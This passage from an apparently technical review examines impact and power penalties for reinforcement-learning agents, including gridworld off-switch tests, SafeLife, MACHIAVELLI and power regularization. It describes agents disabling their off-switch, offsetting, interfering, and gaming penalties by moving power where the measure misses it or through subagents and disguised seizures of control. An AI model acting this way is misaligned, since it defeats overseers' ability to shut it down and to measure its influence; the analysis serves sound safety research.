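The penalty is attainable utility preservation (AUP) with 30 auxiliary reward functions, each of which assigns every state a random number between 0 and 1. Random functions can still detect damage. With γ at 0.996, an agent pursuing one of them does best by going to a highly rewarded state and staying there. If wedging the crate makes half the states unreachable, each function's best state has an even chance of being among them, and the chance that the best states of five functions all remain reachable is only about 3%. Turner and colleagues found that five functions were enough, although a later summary,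 *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, reports that more than five are needed to avoid the mistake consistently in the crate level.

The agent trained for 6,000 episodes in each level. It acted at random for the first 4,000, then took a random action a fifth of the time and the action it estimated to be best otherwise. The default λ was 0.67. With a low γ, the auxiliary values depend mostly on nearby squares, so every step changes them and even walking is heavily penalized. With γ very close to 1, the agent needs much more experience to learn the values.

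Only two of the seven agents learned their behaviour by trial and error. One was an ordinary Q-learner with no penalty, and the other was the basic AUP agent, which compares each action with a single step of inaction. The remaining five were planners that used a perfect model of the level to find the best nine-step plan. The AUP planners took their auxiliary values from the basic AUP agent. A planner's failure shows which behaviour the penalty favours, but not that an agent would learn that behaviour by trial and error.

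| Agent | Crate | Human | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty (learned) | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, one-step comparison (learned) | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, stepwise inaction with rollouts (planner) | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline (planner) | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline (planner) | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
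| AUP, losses only (planner) | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline (planner) | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The agent with no penalty passes the vase and pallet tests because it has no reason to put the vase back or get in the pallet's way. So when another agent fails one of these tests, its penalty caused the failure. In the off-switch level, the agent with no penalty already misbehaves, and the flawed penalties merely fail to stop it.

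### Putting the vase back

Both planners with an inaction baseline show the offsetting described earlier. After collecting the reward for rescuing the vase, they push it back onto the belt, which lowers the penalty because it undoes the result the designer wanted.

Krakovna and colleagues found the same offsetting in trained agents in their 2018 work on side effects. Their agents learned by Q-learning over 10,000 episodes, using an exact model only to work out what the no-op would have done. For each combination of baseline and measure, they tried eight penalty weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that scored best on what the designer really wanted. A real designer would have no such score for choosing the weight, so the failures are stronger evidence than the successes. With the inaction baseline and discounted relative reachability, the agent put the vase back even at the best weight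 and scored 0, on a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour. An agent with no penalty scored 0.98.

Whether the agent offsets depends on small details of the measure. Discounted relative reachability depends on how quickly the agent can get to each state. When the vase is safely off the belt, breaking it takes a few steps, so states with a broken vase are slightly harder to reach than they would be from the baseline, and the agent incurs a small penalty that it can offset. Undiscounted relative reachability depends only on whether the agent can get to a state at all. The agent can still break the vase, so the penalty is zero and there is nothing to offset. If the designer also penalises gains, the offsetting returns, because saving the vase makes new states reachable. No measure produced offsetting with the stepwise inaction baseline.

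Krakovna said in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP that the first version of this level led to "gaming behavior" in which the agent moved the vase on and off the belt, because each rescue earned a new task reward. Her fix, which she called a hack, was to arrange the level so that the agent can never catch up with a vase it has put back.

### Stopping the pallet

The planner with the starting-state baseline takes extra steps to block the pallet, which keeps the world closer to its starting state. This is interference, since the pallet is irrelevant to its task.

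Krakovna and colleagues tested the same incentive with the sushi on the conveyor belt. Agents with a starting-state baseline and either relative reachability or attainable utility learned to take the sushi off the belt and scored 0. The two routes to the goal are equally long, so even a small penalty determines which one an agent takes. An agent with no penalty had no preference between them and scored 0.8 because it occasionally took the wrong one.

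Unreachability, a simple measure of how hard it is to get back to the baseline state, passed the sushi test with the starting-state baseline only because the penalty had no effect on the agent's choice of route. The agent can't restore the starting state in the sushi level whatever it does, so the penalty is always at its maximum. Krakovna described this result on AXRP as an artefact of the gridworld. The same insensitivity led to failure in the crate level, where unreachability scored 0 with every baseline and the other two measures came close to 1.

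Interference could be a more serious problem for a power penalty than it appears in the pallet level. In a note added to the AXRP interview, Krakovna points out that an agent with an incentive to interfere may want control of its environment, to keep it stable and to prevent people from eliminating options. A penalty meant to limit the agent's influence would then give it a reason to seek more. No gridworld level tests this, because the agent in the pallet level can control only the pallet's path.

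### Why the agent disables the off-switch

The off-switch level comes closest to a test of a power penalty, since an agent that stays on can do more than one that shuts down. The learned AUP agent disables the switch, and a short calculation shows how little the penalty discourages it. Take the survival reward as the only auxiliary reward. With γ = 0.996, Turner and colleagues give these values for disabling the switch now and for waiting one step:

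Q(disable) = 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250

Q(no-op) = 0.996/(1 − 0.996) = 249

The difference is only 1 because the no-op delays disabling the switch by a single step. Dividing it by the scale of 249 and multiplying by λ = 0.67 gives a penalty of about 0.003. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, but AUP deducts 0.67 for ending the episode, leaving 0.33. The agent therefore gains more than a hundred times as much from disabling the switch as it loses to the penalty.

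The experiments used random auxiliary rewards instead of the survival reward, but the same reasoning applies. An agent needs to stay on to do well under nearly all of these rewards, so the best policy for nearly all of them also disables the switch one step later.

The learned agent leaves the switch alone only when λ is above 1, and then only because finishing the task no longer pays. The penalty for staying on is still tiny. (For Turner's revised penalty the threshold is 0.125, with the difficulty of interpretation described earlier.)

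Rollouts fix the comparison. The planner compares disabling the switch and then doing nothing until the ninth step with doing nothing throughout. The agent is still on in the first case, with a survival value of 250, and has shut down in the second, with a value of 0. If the scale is still 249, the penalty is now about 0.67. Reaching the goal adds another 0.67, and the total exceeds the task reward of 1, so the planner does not disable the switch.

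By the same calculation, a planner with λ below about 0.5 would disable the switch despite the rollouts. Turner and colleagues varied λ only for the learned agent, so their table doesn't show whether this happens. They found that rollout length made no difference as long as the rollouts covered the relevant events. That condition matters if the agent can choose when to act. A planner that expected to shut down on the twentieth step, but used rollouts of only nine steps, could disable the switch early with almost no penalty.

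The variants that penalise only losses fail no matter how far ahead the comparison extends, because staying on counts as a gain, as it did for the factory robot that hid from shutdown. Krakovna and colleagues confirmed this with trained agents. With the inaction baseline, agents with loss-only versions of relative reachability and attainable utility disabled the switch, while agents penalised for any change did not. They add that penalising any change can also keep an agent from making changes that people want.

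The two sets of experiments gave different results for the starting-state baseline. Turner's planner disables the switch with this baseline because the starting values already account for the agent's ability to disable it later. None of Krakovna's agents with this baseline disabled the switch. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that this is because disabling the switch is irreversible, which makes the starting state unreachable. They also report that their pattern of results didn't hold in an older level where interruption leaves the agent stuck instead of ending the episode. The results therefore depend partly on how a level represents shutdown.

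These agents game the penalty in the sense used here, since their real influence grows while the measure changes little or not at all. But they disable the switch just as an agent with no penalty would, and the measure does not register this. That is much weaker evidence about deliberate concealment than a trained agent with a guard machine would be.

### Rewarding the ability to do future tasks

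*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* starts from the question of why side effects matter at all. Its answer is that people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. An agent that breaks a vase today can't put flowers in it tomorrow. The method therefore adds a reward for being able to complete future tasks:

r_aux(s) = β · D(s) · Σ F(i) · Vᵢ(s)

Each future task i is to reach one particular state. F(i) is the probability of that task, and Vᵢ(s) is γᴺ, where N is the number of steps the agent needs to reach that state from s. D(s) is 1 if the current task has ended and 1 − γ otherwise, which treats each step as having a small chance of being the last. β sets how much future tasks count.

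In this form the reward encourages interference, because a person who eats the sushi makes every future task involving the sushi impossible. The paper's test for an interference incentive is to remove the task reward and check whether the agent can do better than it would by following the baseline policy, such as doing nothing. If it can, the auxiliary reward encourages interference.

The smallest example has two states. By default the world moves irreversibly from the first to the second, but the agent can keep it in the first, which preserves both options. The agent does better by doing this whenever F(1st) > (1 − γ) · F(2nd), where F is the probability of each state's task. With γ = 0.99, the agent interferes unless the second task is at least a hundred times as likely as the first.

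To remove the incentive, the method adds a hypothetical reference agent that has followed the baseline policy. Both agents pursue the same future goal, and the real agent gets its reward only when both have reached it. If the real agent needs N steps and the reference agent needs N′, the value becomes γ^max(N, N′). When the person has eaten the sushi in the baseline, the reference agent can never complete a sushi task, so the real agent gains nothing by saving the sushi.

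The paper proves that this works in worlds without chance. In random worlds, it is harder even to define what the agent should do. Suppose that a person walks in 10% of the time and knocks over a vase. The agent should let the person do so in those cases and still avoid breaking the vase itself in the others. It would have to compare the results of its actions with what would otherwise have happened on that particular occasion. A simulator can replay the same random numbers to find out, but there is no obvious way to do this outside a simulator.

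The exact version with a baseline avoided both interference and side effects in every level where it could run. It ran out of memory on the largest level, a puzzle in which the agent collects three coins and may trap three boxes against the walls on the way. A version that estimates the values with a small neural network ran on every level but gave less reliable results.

| Average number per episode | No auxiliary reward | Future tasks, estimated by a network |
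|---|---|---|
| Sushi taken (no baseline) | 0 | 0.64 |
| Sushi taken (with baseline) | 0 | 0.05 |
| Vase broken | 1 | 0.12 |
| Crate stuck in corner | 1 | 0.22 |
| Boxes trapped, two-coin puzzle | 2 | 0.53 |
| Boxes trapped, three-coin puzzle | 3 | 1.04 |

The network version prevents 88% of side effects in the vase level but only about 65% in the three-coin puzzle. Errors in the estimated values seem to matter more in more complicated levels, though four levels are too few to establish a trend.

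An agent rewarded for keeping the starting state reachable did no better in the coin puzzles than one with no auxiliary reward. Coins disappear when collected, so taking the first one makes the starting state unreachable and forfeits the whole auxiliary reward. Trapping boxes after that doesn't reduce the agent's reward any further. A power penalty with an upper limit would have the same weakness if doing the task already incurred the maximum penalty.

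The future-task method doesn't penalize an agent for being able to do more than the reference agent, so it isn't a power penalty. In deterministic environments, it creates the same incentives as relative reachability with an inaction baseline, one of the penalties that let the agent disable its off-switch. The future-task experiments didn't include an off-switch level.

### Closing the door

Krakovna said on AXRP that in 2018 the vase on the belt led her to conclude that the stepwise baseline was clearly the best. She changed her mind because of the shopping robot described earlier, which can lower its penalty by closing the front door behind it under the inaction baseline but not under the stepwise baseline. The future-task experiments don't include this hypothetical example.

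Closing the door is also offsetting, since the robot undoes its own action. But the open door was only a means of getting to the shop, while the intact vase was the goal of the rescue, and neither baseline distinguishes means from goals. A power penalty has the same problem with a robot that borrows a key to deliver a box, because the designer wants the robot to return the key but leave the box where it was delivered.

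The future-task paper leaves this distinction to the task reward, which the agent should receive in every state where the task remains done. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, doubted that this would be feasible for ambitious tasks. If an AI finds a cure for cancer, people live longer and do all sorts of things, and nobody could list all these good consequences in a reward function. Krakovna agreed that this was hard. She suggested resetting the baseline whenever the agent completes a task, but considered this ad hoc and had no answer that satisfied her.

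Rewarding an agent for finishing its task gives it a reason to avoid shutdown, and Lindner and colleagues see two more problems. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore harm that comes with the finished task. Many tasks also have no finishing point, because the agent earns its reward gradually.

### What a few squares can establish

The main advantage of such small levels is that everyone can agree beforehand on what the agent should do. Running the code also catches mistakes in reasoning. While preparing for the interview, Filan discovered he had been completely wrong about what relative reachability would do in an example from his earlier blog post, because he had missed something in the definition. Krakovna said the same was true for her.

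The levels also isolate causes well. When two planners differ only in their baseline and only one puts the vase back, the baseline must be responsible. Krakovna's agents learned offsetting and interference by simple trial and error, so an agent doesn't have to be clever to find a loophole a few steps away.

A designer learns much less from a passed test than from a failed one. The off-switch level has about 19 states, and the only way to gain power in it is to stay on. None of the levels contains a key, money or parts for a second robot, so the AUP planner that passed all five tests had no chance to use a subagent. Krakovna worries that success in tests could create a false sense of security. Somebody might deploy a very capable system with a penalty that seemed to work, leave out other safeguards because of it, and then find that the system could game the penalty.

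### Problems that the levels leave out

In all these levels, doing nothing is harmless and a move affects only what is nearby. Lindner and colleagues argue that real environments often lack both properties. They give arguments and examples but no experiments of their own.

Both inaction baselines fail in their highway example if the agent takes over from a human driver, because the car is already moving when the episode starts. An unsafe baseline can also hide other damage. Krakovna and colleagues describe a car on a winding road, where doing nothing always ends in a crash. Spilling coffee in the car makes no difference compared with a crash, so the agent incurs no penalty for it. The same would apply to power. If the agent would lose everything by default, a penalty on losses can't account for anything it gives up along the way.

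In chaotic surroundings, a penalty tends to block every action. For this case, Lindner and colleagues distinguish typical actions, such as moving, from atypical ones, such as firing a weapon. Blocking atypical actions does little harm, but an agent that can't move is useless. The penalty also doesn't distinguish a harmless change in the weather from a hurricane.

A better model of the world makes this worse, since an agent that can predict more consequences has more of them to avoid. A designer could describe the world more coarsely, such as by tracking total sales instead of individual customers, but the weather would still change, and an advanced agent might develop more detailed descriptions of its own. Lindner and colleagues prefer an idea from Armstrong and Levinstein, though in 2021 they knew of no working version. The penalty would compare how likely each outcome is with and without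 the agent's actions, averaged over all the disturbances the agent doesn't cause, instead of comparing two particular futures. If the weather is unpredictable either way, a small action by the agent hardly changes the probabilities.

The rollouts that fixed the off-switch test assume that the agent takes one action and then stops. A simulated agent that jumps therefore can't plan its landing, so the penalty treats every jump as a fall. Lindner and colleagues suggest simulating the agent's actual policy instead. However, Armstrong's examples showed that a subagent can recognise and respond to a rollout of anything other than inaction.

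A penalty that ignores the value of an effect can reward the chemical plant for producing less waste of a more toxic kind, and it can also prevent good side effects. If the agent discovered a way to remove carbon dioxide from the air at no cost, people would want it to go ahead, but a penalty on impact would discourage it. Attainable utility could in principle separate good effects from bad ones if the designer chose auxiliary rewards that reflect what people value, but the designer would then have to specify values for the whole environment, which the penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

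One of their proposals is to have a high penalty prompt the agent to ask its designer for feedback, rather than only reduce its reward, especially when the task reward and the penalty conflict. That could help with an agent whose impact is large and visible, but not with the toxic waste, which keeps the penalty low, or with an agent that has moved its power somewhere the penalty doesn't measure.

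## Larger experiments with power and side-effect penalties

Four other studies tested similar penalties in environments larger than the gridworlds. Such a study can reveal gaming only if the researchers also measured the agent's influence, or at least the harm it did, using a different measure from the one they penalised.

### Attainable utility in the Game of Life

Conway's Game of Life is a grid on which every cell is alive or dead. A dead cell comes to life if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a live cell dies unless it has two or three live neighbours. SafeLife, a set of test environments by Wainwright and Eckersley, adds an agent that walks around the grid and can create or destroy live cells next to it. These rules don't apply in the eight squares around the agent, so the agent can disrupt a moving pattern by coming near it. The agent gets reward for building grey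 cells in marked areas or, in one task, for removing red cells. The levels also contain green cells, which don't affect the reward.

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tested AUP on four SafeLife tasks. The randomly generated levels have billions of states, and a small disturbance can keep spreading after the agent moves on.

The researchers needed an auxiliary reward that an agent could learn in a world of this size. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and they used its observations to train an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each view of the grid and then tries to reconstruct it. Here the autoencoder compressed each view to a single number. The researchers used that number as the only auxiliary reward and did not design it around the green cells. The agent spent the next million steps learning Q-values for it,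 and the last 3.9 million steps training on the task reward minus the AUP penalty, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

The researchers scored side effects separately from the penalty, by how much the green cells at the end differed from what they would have been without the agent. Disturbing one green pattern typically adds 4 to the score. Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh explain in *Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators* that SafeLife simulates another 1,000 steps after the agent finishes, so delayed damage counts too. They also point out that when the score is divided by the number of green cells, destroying every green cell gives a score of 1, but an agent that makes extra green cells grow can score above 1.

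The main comparison is with an agent that used the same learning algorithm, PPO, on the task reward alone.

| Task | AUP's side effects, relative to PPO | AUP's task reward, relative to PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Building cells, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Building cells, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Building cells, with sources that keep producing yellow cells | 39% | 111% |
| Removing red cells | About 75% | About the same |

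The penalty worked in all four tasks but did little when the agent had to remove red cells. On the task with more green cells, the AUP agent also earned less than the unpenalised agents and took about 780 steps per episode, compared with 472 for PPO.

A much cruder penalty, which counted every cell that differed from its starting value, caused fewer side effects than AUP on both tasks. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli explain that when nothing else in the level moves, counting changed cells is nearly the same as counting disturbed green cells, which is how the test measured side effects. In levels where sources kept producing yellow cells, the agent with this penalty wandered erratically and usually earned no reward.

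On the easiest task, raising the final λ from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the side-effect score from 2.19 to 0.99 but also cut the reward from 30.9 to 12.1, and at λ = 5 the agent stopped moving. On the same task, using four auxiliary rewards instead of one lowered the reward to 9.6 and raised the side-effect score to 3.77, close to the 4.25 of an agent with no penalty. With eight, the agent earned almost no reward.

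This surprised Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, because more auxiliary functions had helped in the gridworlds. They suspect that one function is enough because wrecking a pattern lowers the attainable utility for most goals, but that doesn't explain why using four does harm. From their description, all the auxiliary rewards in this comparison come from the autoencoder's one number, so the comparison is probably weak evidence of what a more varied set would do.

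The size of the benefit is also uncertain. In the main comparison, AUP had 28% of PPO's side effects on the easiest task, but with the same settings on other random levels, it had just over half. The agents in the main comparison trained on only eight levels at a time, and the researchers tested them on those same levels. When every episode took place in a new level, the best version of AUP kept PPO's reward and reduced side effects by about a fifth.

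The green cells provide a real check on the penalty, since an agent that kept its auxiliary Q-values steady while wrecking the level would have scored badly. But they measure harm, and nobody measured what the agents were able to do by the end. The levels also offer little power to gain. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli mention that the auxiliary values may not reflect effects at a distance, which is a possible loophole. The Game of Life has patterns that travel across the grid by themselves, so an agent could in principle release one and let it do damage elsewhere. The paper reports no agent that did so.

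### Power as a score in text games

MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that Pan and colleagues released in 2023, has a measure called power. The benchmark consists of 134 text games with more than 572,000 scenes, in which the player reads a passage and picks one of several options. Labels record how each scene relates to the player's power, other characters' well-being and ethical rules such as those against lying and stealing.

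Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, re-ran several of the benchmark's agents on ten of its games and added a method of their own. The benchmark defines power as the ability to influence the state of the world. Its score for a playthrough with scenes c₁ to cₙ is

Power = Σ [physical(cₜ) + money(cₜ) + well-being(cₜ) + social(cₜ)]

where the four terms stand for physical energy, economic power, effects on well-being and social influence. Mujtaba and colleagues average this over ten playthroughs and rescale it so that an agent choosing at random scores 100.

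Their ordinary agent was a Q-learner that trained for 50,000 steps on each game to win points. A second agent, from the original benchmark, had an "artificial conscience". A language model predicted how immoral, harmful or power-seeking each option was, and training lowered the option's Q-value by a fixed amount if the prediction exceeded a threshold:

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − λ · [1 if predicted harm is above the threshold, otherwise 0]

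The method that Mujtaba and colleagues added, policy shaping, leaves the ordinary agent's training alone and intervenes only when it chooses an option. Separate classifiers estimate which options carry a given label, and the final probabilities are a mixture:

π(a) = (1 − α) · P_RL(a) + α · P_label(a)

P_RL comes from the trained agent's Q-values, and P_label is higher for options that seem less likely to have the label. With α = 1, the choice depends only on the classifier.

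| Agent | Points (% of those available) | Power | Ethical violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Ordinary agent | 29.7 | 164 | 162 |
| Artificial conscience | 27.7 | 106 | 106 |
| Policy shaping, α = 0.2 | 19.2 | 103 | 106 |
| Policy shaping, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 96 | 100 |
| Policy shaping, α = 1 | 11.9 | 88 | 95 |

The artificial conscience reduced power almost to the random agent's level and lost only 7% of the points. Mujtaba and colleagues emphasise that their method, policy shaping, reduces violations and power further and needs no retraining. But it lost nearly half the points at α = 0.5, and at α = 1 the agent scored no more than the random agent. For somebody who also wants the task done, the artificial conscience looks like the better choice in these ten games.

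The artificial conscience penalises immorality, harm and power together, so these figures don't show how much the power term contributed. Scores also varied widely between games. The ordinary agent's physical power score averaged 173 across the ten games, with a standard deviation of 193.

### What a low power score leaves out

To label physical power, annotators were asked about the physical impact of the player's actions in a scene. For social power, they were asked how much direct influence the player exerts on other characters and how many characters it affects. These questions are about power the player uses, but the benchmark defines power as an ability. If a player spent the whole game collecting blackmail material and never used it, the labels would show little power, even though the player could now ruin many other characters.

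Spying has its own label, as one of the ethical violations, and doesn't count towards power. Mujtaba and colleagues found that power tended to rise and fall with killing, physical harm and stealing, but to move in the opposite direction from deception and spying. They think this reflects how the games are written, since a scene often offers a milder wrong, such as a lie, as the alternative to a violent one. An agent under pressure to lower its power score may therefore lie and spy more. The evidence is only a correlation among steered agents, but one would expect this kind of substitution from a penalty that covers open uses of power better than quiet ones.

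The labels also count things that few people would call power. *Just Ask Jev* (2026), which tests an automatic detector of bad behaviour, gives an example in which an option to take an afternoon nap has the power label and an option to pose as a rich guest does not. This may be because the well-being question covers the player character as well as everyone else, so a pleasant rest could raise the score.

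Another problem is that *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) gives each action the label of the scene that follows. That label is fixed in advance, so it can't depend on allies or money the player collected ten scenes earlier. The score is a sum over scenes, so a playthrough that ends early can also score lower simply because it has fewer scenes.

Policy shaping also introduces errors from its classifiers. They find 85% to 89% of the choices that carry a power label, but they also flag many that don't. The accuracy figures that Mujtaba and colleagues report imply that only about 11% of the choices flagged for physical power have that label, and about 30% of those flagged for money. Avoiding wrongly flagged choices can lower the agent's score without reducing its power.

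Perfect classifiers would not have solved the problem either, because minimising one kind of power left most of the rest in place. The study's "oracle" agents see the true labels, and each minimises one of them. The oracle for money brought its money score down to 39, and the oracle for social influence brought that score down to 31, but the oracles' total power still averaged 89.

The final scores provide a limited check, because the artificial conscience acts on predictions while the benchmark scores the agent by the actual labels. An agent that merely fooled the predictor would still have a high score, which would reveal the problem. But the scores would not reveal an agent whose influence took a form that the labels miss, and the study has no other measure that could.

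### Penalising other agents' power

*The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Dennis, 2023) penalises an agent for letting its partners have power over it. The penalty is meant for teams such as an assembly line, which is efficient but stops if one worker fails or turns hostile.

They define the power of agent j over agent i as the difference j could make to i's reward by acting against i for a single step:

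power = (i's expected reward if j acts as usual) − (i's expected reward if j takes the worst possible action for i on this step)

After that one step, all agents return to their usual behaviour. Each agent maximises its task reward minus λ times the total power its partners have over it along the way.

In the simplest example, an agent can choose an action worth 3 that its partner could reduce to 0, or a safe action worth 2 whatever the partner does. The penalty lowers the value of the first action to 3 − 3λ, so the agent chooses the safe action once λ is above 1/3. Li and Dennis prove that there is always a stable set of policies, in which each agent balances reward and power as well as it can given the others' policies.

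They require this balance to hold in every state, including states the team would normally never reach. If the penalty applied only at the start, a team that had avoided the assembly line would adopt it as soon as one member failed. The penalty accounts for only one deviation, so after it happened, the remaining agents would have no reason to expect another and would trust the faulty member more than before.

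Li and Dennis compare two training methods. Sample Based Power Regularization has a probability λ on each step of replacing a partner's action with a hostile one, so the agent learns to cope. Power Regularization via Intrinsic Motivation (PRIM) calculates the partner's power on every step and subtracts it from the reward. PRIM needs a simulator that can return to an earlier state and try the hostile action.

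The larger tests use a version of the cooking game Overcooked. One cook can reach only onions and the other only tomatoes, and every soup needs three of the same ingredient. Each cook has a distant private pot, and they share a closer one. If one cook uses the shared pot, the team can make nine soups in the time available, which is the maximum. However, the other cook can then ruin a soup by dropping in the wrong ingredient, which nobody can take out. If both use their private pots, they make eight soups and neither can spoil the other's. In a more dangerous version, the ingredients are chemicals, and mixing them causes an explosion with a penalty of 100,000.

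| Training | Ordinary version: task reward | Ordinary version: power over each cook | Explosive version: task reward | Explosive version: power over each cook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 104.9 | 217 and 204 | 104.7 | 139,950 and 242,364 |
| Random hostile actions | 94.2 | 118 and 71 | 105.0 | 297,351 and 78,370 |
| PRIM | 94.4 | 86 and 77 | 94.2 | 138 and 132 |

With λ = 0.25 in the ordinary version, both methods gave up about a tenth of the reward and reduced power by roughly half or more. The explosive version used λ = 0.0001, so a hostile action occurred on average once in 10,000 steps. That was too rare for the first method to learn from reliably, and its agents kept a dangerous arrangement. PRIM accounts for the hostile action on every step but gives it a small weight, so it nearly eliminated the risk.

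Li and Dennis calculated these figures by simulating what followed each action a partner could take, rather than using the estimates that the agents had trained on. This would expose an agent that had exploited errors in the estimates, and none seems to have done so. Because the simulation calculates the same definition more accurately, it can't reveal gaps in the definition itself.

One gap is that the penalty measures power using only single-step deviations. Suppose a partner can flood a room only by opening two valves in succession, and it normally closes any valve it finds open. If it opens one valve and then returns to normal, it closes the valve again and nothing happens, so its measured power is zero. Li and Dennis leave longer deviations to future work. An agent could in principle avoid the penalty by moving towards arrangements in which serious sabotage takes two steps, though their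 results include no example of this.

With more than two agents, Li and Dennis average power over the partners, which hides whether one partner holds most of it. If one of ten partners could reduce the agent's reward by 100 and the others couldn't reduce it at all, the average is 10, the same as if each partner could reduce it by 10. The method is supposed to prevent the first kind of team, in which one member is dangerous. Li and Dennis acknowledge that the best way to combine the numbers is an open question.

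The measure makes sense within a team of agents that all have the penalty, because each agent then gives its partners less power over its reward. Using it to restrain a single agent that works for people would be a mistake. Anyone who can switch the agent off has a great deal of power over its reward, so the penalty would give the agent a reason to escape that person's control.

### Letting observed harm set the penalty weight

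All these experiments depend on a good choice of λ. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust it while the agent is working. Their penalty has the same form as AUP, but any scoring functions can replace the auxiliary Q-values, such as a smaller language model's ratings of how honest each action is. A safe default action replaces the no-op. The agent picks the available action with the highest usefulness minus λ times the penalty. It then observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1, which records whether something bad happened, and λ changes by

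η(ℓ − α)

where α is the rate of loss that the designer will tolerate and η sets the size of the adjustments. Harm therefore raises λ, and a harmless step lowers it slightly. Overman and Bayati argue that a fixed λ becomes too lax when an environment grows more dangerous and too strict when it grows safer.

They prove that after step t the average loss is at most

α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/(t + 1)

where λ₀ is the starting weight and λ̄ is the weight at which the agent would always choose the default. The second term shrinks towards zero, so in the long run the loss rate doesn't exceed the target. The proof makes no assumption about which situations the agent meets, and it holds even if an adversary picks them.

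It assumes that the default action never causes a loss, that the agent observes losses accurately, and that every other action has a penalty above zero. Delays in observing losses, or random errors that average out, only slow convergence, but errors that consistently favour the agent can leave the true loss rate permanently above the target.

The four hypothetical plans from earlier show what the guarantee achieves when the score underestimates a plan's power. Suppose that waiting is the default and that the designer notices every seizure of control afterwards and records a loss of 1, with α = 0.05, η = 0.1 and λ starting at 0. Each seizure raises λ by 0.095. The agent seizes control 190 times before λ reaches 18, where waiting scores higher than the disguised seizure and the agent stops. After that, λ drifts down until the agent seizes control again, which happens about once in 20 steps.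 The loss rate settles at 5%, as the theorem guarantees, but the agent never does any modest work.

If the disguised seizure had a measured power of 0.01 instead of 0.5, λ would have to reach 900, which would take about 9,500 seizures. With a measured power of zero, no λ would be high enough, which is why the theorem excludes that case. Overman and Bayati prove more generally that the weight needed to ensure safety is at most B/κ, where B is the largest advantage in usefulness that any action has over the default and κ is the smallest penalty for any harmful action. The guarantee therefore depends on the scoring functions distinguishing harmful actions from the default, and the worse they do this, the more harm the agent does before λ is high enough to stop it.

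Even a single seizure of control may also be unacceptable. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that a method that controls a long-run rate is less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes.

The method was tested on two MACHIAVELLI games. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated how useful each option was, and five copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the options for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. In *Hero of Kendrickstone*, an unrestrained agent had a violation rate of 21.5%. With a target of 10%, the rate was 10.9%, and the average reward fell only from 54 to 49. In *Pendragon Rising*, the same target lowered the rate from 30% to 8.2%, but the reward fell from 435 to 332.

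These results are weak evidence about power because the violations come from a list of 13 categories, such as killing and stealing, that doesn't include the benchmark's four power scores. The violation rate is also used to adjust λ, so a rate near the target mainly confirms that the adjustment works. Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted the violations, and the study has no separate measure of influence or harm that could reveal what Claude missed.

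The penalty measures power only if the designer chooses scoring functions that measure it. The penalty uses absolute differences, so an option that all five overseers rate as kinder than the default gets the same penalty as one they rate as less kind by the same amount.

The method would also be difficult to apply to power, because power that an agent has gained but not yet used harms nobody, so no loss appears and λ keeps falling. A designer could count the gain itself as a loss, but would then need a reliable way to detect gains in power, including those that the scoring functions miss.

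## Rewarding human power instead of penalising the agent's

A power penalty gives an agent a reason to keep its own measured power low. In Armstrong's examples, a robot does this by moving abilities to places the measure doesn't cover. Some researchers instead measure what people are able to do and reward the agent for preserving or increasing it.

Rewarding human power looks harder to game in one respect than penalising the agent's. If a machine takes control away from people, measured human power should fall no matter who built it, so building a subagent no longer helps the agent. But the reward doesn't measure the agent's own influence, and the agent calculates it from its own model of what people can do.

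### Counting the goals a person can reach

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, define a goal as a set of states that a person might want, such as all the states in which the box is in the kitchen. Their AI, which they call the robot, never tries to work out which goal a person actually has. For every goal g on a list, it estimates the probability V(g) that the person would reach g if they wanted to. The person's power, in bits, is

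W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ

All goals have the same weight. The exponent ζ is above 1, which favours goals that the person can reach reliably. With ζ = 2, a person who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂ 2 = 1 bit of power, while a person who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, has log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits.

The probabilities account for human error, habits, social norms and mistaken beliefs about other people, so options that confuse people add little. If each option leads to a different goal, the robot offers about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, where β measures how reliably the person picks the right one. With β = 3 and ζ = 2, it offers about 19. A robot that maximised empowerment, the information measure described earlier, would offer as many as it could.

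When all goals have equal weight, measured power depends heavily on which goals are listed. Suppose a person can achieve 100 goals about where to stand and one about voting. Taking away the vote while opening a door to ten more squares raises the person's power from log₂ 101 to log₂ 110, a gain of 0.12 bits. Relative reachability has the same problem because it weights all states equally.

### Adding up power over people and time

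A simple total would let the robot take power from one person whenever somebody else gained more. Heitzig and Potham instead convert each person's power back into an effective number of goals, Xᵢ = 2^Wᵢ, and add up the reciprocals. The robot's reward at each moment is

U = −(Σ 1/Xᵢ^ξ)^η

The reward is always negative and rises towards zero as people gain power. A larger ξ protects people with little power more. When ξ = 1 and each person has many options, taking one option from someone requires giving two to another person who has equally many, or five to a person who has twice as many.

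With ξ = 1, the formula also protects a person's last choice in a group of two. If both people have two options, the reciprocals add up to 1. If one person is left with a single option, that person's reciprocal alone is 1, so no number of extra options for the other person can make up for the loss.

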